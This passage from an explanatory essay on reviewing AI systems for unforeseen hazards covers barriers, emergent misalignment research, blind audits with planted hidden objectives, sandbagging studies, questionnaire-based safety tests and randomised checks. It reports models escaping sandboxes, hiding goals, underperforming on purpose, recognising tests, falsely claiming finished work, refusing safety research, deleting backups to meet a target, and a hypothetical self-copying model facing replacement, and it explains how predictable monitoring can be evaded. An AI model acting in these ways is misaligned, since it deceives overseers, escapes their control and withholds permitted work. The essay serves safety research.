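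MIRI's dialogue recommends a similar approach for AI, in which a system that discovers a new ability waits for an operator to approve its use. Otherwise, an operator must notice the ability and press a stop button in time. The STPA analysis of the AI laboratory showed how this can fail, since a correct stop command could arrive after the harmful code was already running.

#### Barriers have assumptions too

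A barrier blocks a route that reviewers didn't list only if the route passes through it. The separate backup is safe if the agent has no login, the two systems share no weakness and no employee will restore the agent's access on request. Suppose each assumption independently has a 98% chance of being true. The chance that at least one is false is then 1 − 0.98^3, or about 6%.

That is slightly worse than the 5% chance that one random fault gets past the 95 guards. But a system that recognizes open routes always gets past the guards, while the barrier still fails only 6% of the time. Three assumptions are also much easier to recheck every week than 100 routes. However, the 6% figure holds only if the reviewers know all of the barrier's assumptions, and an assumption they miss causes the same problem as a route they miss.

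The 2026 incidents show that barriers are useful but limited. A closed network would have kept the Claude models away from outsiders regardless of their reasoning, but the people in charge wrongly assumed the network was closed. OpenAI's models, however, escaped from a sandbox that was closed.

Yudkowsky thinks barriers of this kind will fail against a sufficiently capable AI because the people who operate them are not secure either. Arbital gives the example of a perfect tic-tac-toe player. On the board it can only draw against a competent human, but the computer it runs on is part of the real world, where it has many more options. Nobody has tested a barrier against a system that far beyond human ability, so both sides are extrapolating.

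#### What a surprise means

Arbital also compares Deep Blue with RandomBlue, an imaginary player that picks moves at random with the probabilities an observer would assign to Deep Blue's moves. A move the observer thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the move is probably good for a reason the observer missed.

When an AI agent is good at finding ways to finish its tasks, an odd action may be the first sign of a route missing from the reviewer's list. A reviewer who moves on because no harm followed may miss it. MIRI reports that the developers of OpenBSD, a secure operating system, treat any bug that might crash the system as a critical security hole. Even a harmless crash shows that the developers were wrong about how their system works.

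### Emergent misalignment, which researchers did not foresee

In early 2025, researchers found by accident that a small amount of training on bad code could make a language model behave badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. They called this "emergent misalignment". The finding is a useful test of foresight because they also checked whether their colleagues would have expected it.

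Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes a finding that Jan Betley and Owain Evans, of the nonprofit Truthful AI, and their colleagues came across while testing whether a model could describe behavior it had learned in training. They trained models, including GPT-4o, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. The model then rated the security of its code at 15 on a scale of 1 to 100, and its alignment at 40.

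The researchers first asked for a napalm recipe, which the model refused to provide. A reviewer who checked only for refusals of dangerous requests would have passed the model. The researchers then asked harmless questions, such as what to do when bored, and the model sometimes recommended dangerous activities or said AI should enslave humans. It gave clearly misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions and 5.9% of a larger set.

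OpenAI's 2022 analysis of Codex listed insecure code as a hazard for the people who use it. The 2025 experiment revealed a different hazard, which is that training a model on insecure code changes how it treats people in general. Evans told 80,000 Hours, in *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, that he knew of no theory that had predicted this.

#### The survey

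Before publishing, the group showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in among plausible alternatives, and asked how surprising each would be. According to the group's announcement, quoted in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025), these other researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility toward humans.

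This was a good design because people who already know a result tend to think they would have predicted it. It also showed, as a search for earlier predictions could not, that respondents considered the hazard unlikely even with it on a list in front of them. A more imaginative team might have listed the hazard, but would then probably have underestimated its likelihood.

The survey, which Evans calls "little", covered only one discovery. Researchers are also more likely to run such a survey when they have found something surprising. The survey therefore shows that experts can fail to foresee an important failure, but not how often this happens.

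#### Prediction after the discovery

Researchers who know about a phenomenon can learn to predict parts of it. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used each model's internal activity before the harmful training to measure how close 822 test prompts were to the harmful training examples. They then trained the models and scored their answers for malice. Prompts closer to the training examples tended to get more malicious answers. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data.

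A developer could use this correlation to choose test questions. But Li and colleagues reported it for the layer of each model where it was strongest, and calculated it from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so predictions for single prompts are probably less accurate. Their method also only estimates where a known kind of misalignment will appear, and does not reveal unknown kinds.

The phenomenon also varies with the model and the format of the training data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that a 2026 replication found it in GPT-4o but consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. When Li and colleagues rewrote training examples in a different format without changing their content, such as by turning medical advice into code, the misalignment rate fell by 52.5% on average. A reviewer who had tried only one model and one format might have concluded that the hazard did not exist.

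Knowing about a hazard also doesn't guarantee that anyone checks for it. Anthropic uses internal versions of its models that answer every request, including harmful ones, to measure their most dangerous abilities. Evans told 80,000 Hours in mid-2026 that some of these versions had recently turned out to be somewhat misaligned, which nobody had intended. By then, emergent misalignment had been in the literature for more than a year.

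#### Faults that depend on the topic

Developers can reduce emergent misalignment by mixing good examples into the training data or by training on them afterward. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that these remedies may hide the misalignment instead of removing it. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a harmful ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. When the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

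In another experiment, the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 25% when the model was told to format its answers like code.

Asking more questions of the usual kind would not have helped much in either case. The reviewers would have had to guess the topic or format that brought out the fault. Developers have an advantage because they can search their training data for unusual groups of examples and test the model in similar contexts.

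### Blind audits of models with planted faults

Researchers can measure how well reviewers detect faults by secretly planting one in a model. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described such an audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a Claude model the hidden objective of exploiting errors in the software that scores its replies during training. To do this, they trained it on documents about supposed errors, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these errors. They also trained it not to reveal the objective.

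Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with a model. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data all identified its objective. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not identify the objective.

Access to the model's weights and training data therefore seems to matter a great deal. But only four teams took part, and three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to nearly 100%. The teams also knew that the model had a hidden objective, whereas reviewers of a new model don't know whether there is anything to find. And the training data contained documents that described the supposed errors, while a fault that arises by accident may leave no such trace.

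Anthropic later had an AI agent investigate the same model, and the agent found the hidden objective in about 13% of its attempts. The success rate rose to 42% when another program combined the findings of many separate investigations.

Deliberately poor work is harder to detect. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, also from 2025, Jordan Taylor and colleagues trained some models to hide their abilities in tests, and a separate team could not reliably tell them from honest ones. Some imitated a weaker model so well that the team could not identify them from their answers. Briefly training a model on a correct answer restored its hidden abilities, but sometimes raised an honest model's score too, so reviewers who relied on this method might accuse an honest model.

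Anthropic's own model organism exercises have had similar results, with several successes and then a failure when the fault appeared only under unusual conditions.

Experiments like these show how much confidence a clean review deserves. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed cases. They made the setting realistic enough that the models could not reliably distinguish its records from those of real use. Realism makes a clean result more convincing, but readers also need to know how often the test would catch a model that does sabotage research. The researchers also found that two of the Claude models often refused to help with safety research at all, which they would have missed if they had recorded only whether sabotage occurred.

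### Asking a model what it would do

Many safety tests resemble questionnaires. The model reads a short description of a situation, then chooses an answer or says what it would do. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that these answers are weak evidence of how an agent built on the same model will behave. A psychologist who designs a questionnaire about extraversion has to show that people with high scores are more outgoing, but designers of safety tests rarely show that a model's answers match an agent's behavior.

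The critique identifies four differences between a model that answers a question and an agent at work:

- **Inputs:** the model gets a few sentences that point out the moral issue, while the agent gets a mass of emails, files and messages.
- **Outputs:** the model often picks from a short list, while the agent puts together its own series of actions.
- **Interaction:** the model usually answers once, while the agent reacts to the results of its earlier actions.
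- **Internal processing:** the software around the agent gives it a memory and prompts it to plan.

In one example, a model reads in a questionnaire that its developer will replace it tomorrow, and has to answer whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent might get the same information from a cheerful email about a new version, between messages about lunch and the company's fire safety policy. Nobody would ask the agent about copying itself, so it would have to generate that idea on its own.

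Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in conversation but carried them out as agents. In another study, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in longer tasks with tools. These experiments support the critique directly. Other evidence the two researchers cite is less relevant because it concerns ability. For example, one model with tools scored 27.3% on a set of questions about time, while a similar model without tools scored 3.9%. A safety reviewer could infer little from those scores about how either model would behave. The two researchers call their evidence preliminary.

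In the simulated reruns of the AISI incident, Claude Mythos 5 often attacked even though it gave the right answer about the harm when asked, so a questionnaire would have missed the problem.

Asking a model questions can still reveal faults. Betley's group discovered emergent misalignment by asking a model harmless questions, and the first clue was the model's low rating of its own alignment. A bad answer is a good reason to investigate, but good answers are much weaker evidence that an agent is safe, particularly if the questions make it obvious which answers the reviewers want.

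### Help from AI

Reviewers can use AI to help them look for the hazards of a system more capable than they are. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, a 2025 position paper, proposes that language models carry out parts of a modified STPA while people oversee the critical steps. It argues that few developers use methods like STPA because they take a lot of work and require experienced safety engineers.

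Using a language model for part of STPA makes sense because much of the work is repetitive. The table of commands for the AI laboratory had 21 rows, and a thorough analyst must check each one for four kinds of unsafe control action, which means answering 84 questions before writing any loss scenarios. A language model could draft all 84 answers quickly, and an engineer could spend the time judging them.

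An AI agent could also help with the diagram, where omissions do the most damage. If it could read the company's access logs, it might notice that the billing software reads the customer database every night, a connection nobody had thought to include. The paper gives a worked example of its approach and claims that many seemingly unanticipated problems can be anticipated. That is plausible, but a blind comparison like the one at the fertilizer plant would be much stronger evidence than a worked example.

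Several AI analysts may not give independent opinions. If ten copies of one model produce nearly the same list of hazards, they may agree only because they share blind spots. The capture-recapture estimate fails for the same reason when one team copies another's list.

#### Errors that reviewers don't notice

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute consider a more ambitious plan, in which AI agents do most of the research into whether their successors are safe. They argue that this could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

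They focus on tasks that lack clear criteria for success and that people systematically misjudge. Deciding what is missing from a list of hazards is probably such a task, since nobody has a complete list to compare it with. They expect AI errors to be harder to find than human errors on these tasks.

Developers train AI on human approval, which removes the errors that people notice and leaves the rest. Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 errors, of which reviewers notice 80. If training eliminates 90% of the noticeable errors and none of the others, 28 remain, of which reviewers find 8 and miss 20. Because they used to find 80, they may wrongly conclude that the work is ten times as reliable.

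AI can also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't look for them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming under the file name "scheming_test.py", which gives away its purpose to the model being tested. Agents produce a lot of work quickly, which pressures people to review it in a hurry. More capable agents may eventually use arguments that people cannot follow.

The reason most relevant to a final safety rating is that the errors may be related. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Whether the papers' errors are related can greatly change the final estimate. Suppose reviewers start with a 10% estimate that the model is scheming, and each paper was certain to find a reassuring result if the model is honest but had only a 50% chance of finding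 one if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the ten results reduce the estimate to about 0.01%.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case all ten papers would be reassuring whatever the model was like. A scheming model would then pass all ten about 20% of the time, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5^10 ≈ 0.2. The estimate after the ten papers is

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2%

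This is about 200 times the estimate for independent papers, even though none of the papers' experiments contains a mistake. Ten more papers based on the same theory would hardly change it.

Bowkis and colleagues do not measure whether AI research contains more hidden errors than human research. They cite signs of carelessness in current models, such as GPT-5.5 falsely reporting in 29% of samples that it had finished impossible coding tasks, but they acknowledge that many such errors are relatively easy to catch today. They suggest experiments that could settle part of the question, such as having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team tries to find them with AI help.

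Using models from several developers might reduce shared errors. The study by Li and colleagues provides a little evidence for this. They had GPT-5.4 score answers for malice and compared samples of its scores with those of people and of two models from other companies. The rank correlation was about 0.6 in both comparisons. If the models had strongly shared a bias that people don't have, they should have agreed with each other more than with people. But scoring answers is much easier than finding an unlisted hazard, and models from different companies learn from similar text.

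### What a checklist can do

How useful a checklist is depends on why the system fails. The system may make mistakes, search hard for a way to succeed at its task, or work against the review.

| The system | What determines which failure happens | Most useful items on a checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Makes mistakes | Chance and circumstances | Known failures and their controls |
| Searches hard for success | Whichever open route helps with the task | Whether the task is possible within the rules; whether the barriers hold |
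| Works against the review | Whichever route the reviewers are not watching | Checks that don't depend on the system's cooperation |

A list of past failures works well for mistakes, such as when the database agent sometimes misreads which accounts are inactive. Each item that leads to a working control prevents some accidents, and a missing item allows only the accidents it would have prevented, so reviewers can make such a system much safer without a complete list. The MIT repository and Microsoft's taxonomy are most useful for this kind of failure.

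Suppose a company tells an agent to free up 40% of its storage space, and the only large files the agent can find are the backups. The agent may delete them to reach the target, without intending harm. Listing more ways to delete a backup would be less useful than asking whether the agent can reach the target legitimately, whether it can report failure, and whether its login gives it access to the backups. Reviewers can answer all three questions without predicting what the agent will do.

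The Claude models in the 2026 incidents seem to belong in this category, since Anthropic found that none of them had a goal beyond its exercise. Anthropic then asked its partners mostly for checks of the task and its surroundings, which this analysis supports.

A system that wants to pass a review can use the checklist to learn what reviewers will look at. It may also recognize when it is being tested and behave well until the test ends. *AGI Ruin* concludes that people can't rely on watching a system's behavior to learn anything it might want to hide. There is no clear case of a released model consistently working against a review, so the evidence comes mainly from models that researchers trained to hide something.

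A checklist can still make sure the people involved do their part. It can require that activity logs go to a computer the agent cannot write to, that someone other than the agent checks the barriers, and that the reviewers have recently found a planted fault using the same methods.

It can also require unpredictable checks. Suppose a harmful change is in one of 100 places, and the reviewers have time to inspect 30 places a week. If they always inspect the same 30 and the system knows which, it can hide the change elsewhere and they will never find it. If they draw 30 at random each week, they have a 30% chance of finding it in any given week and a 76% chance within four weeks (1 − 0.7^4), wherever the system hid it. This works only if the system cannot predict the draw or move the change in time, and if the reviewers would recognize the change when they saw it, which the air conditioner example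 shows they might not.
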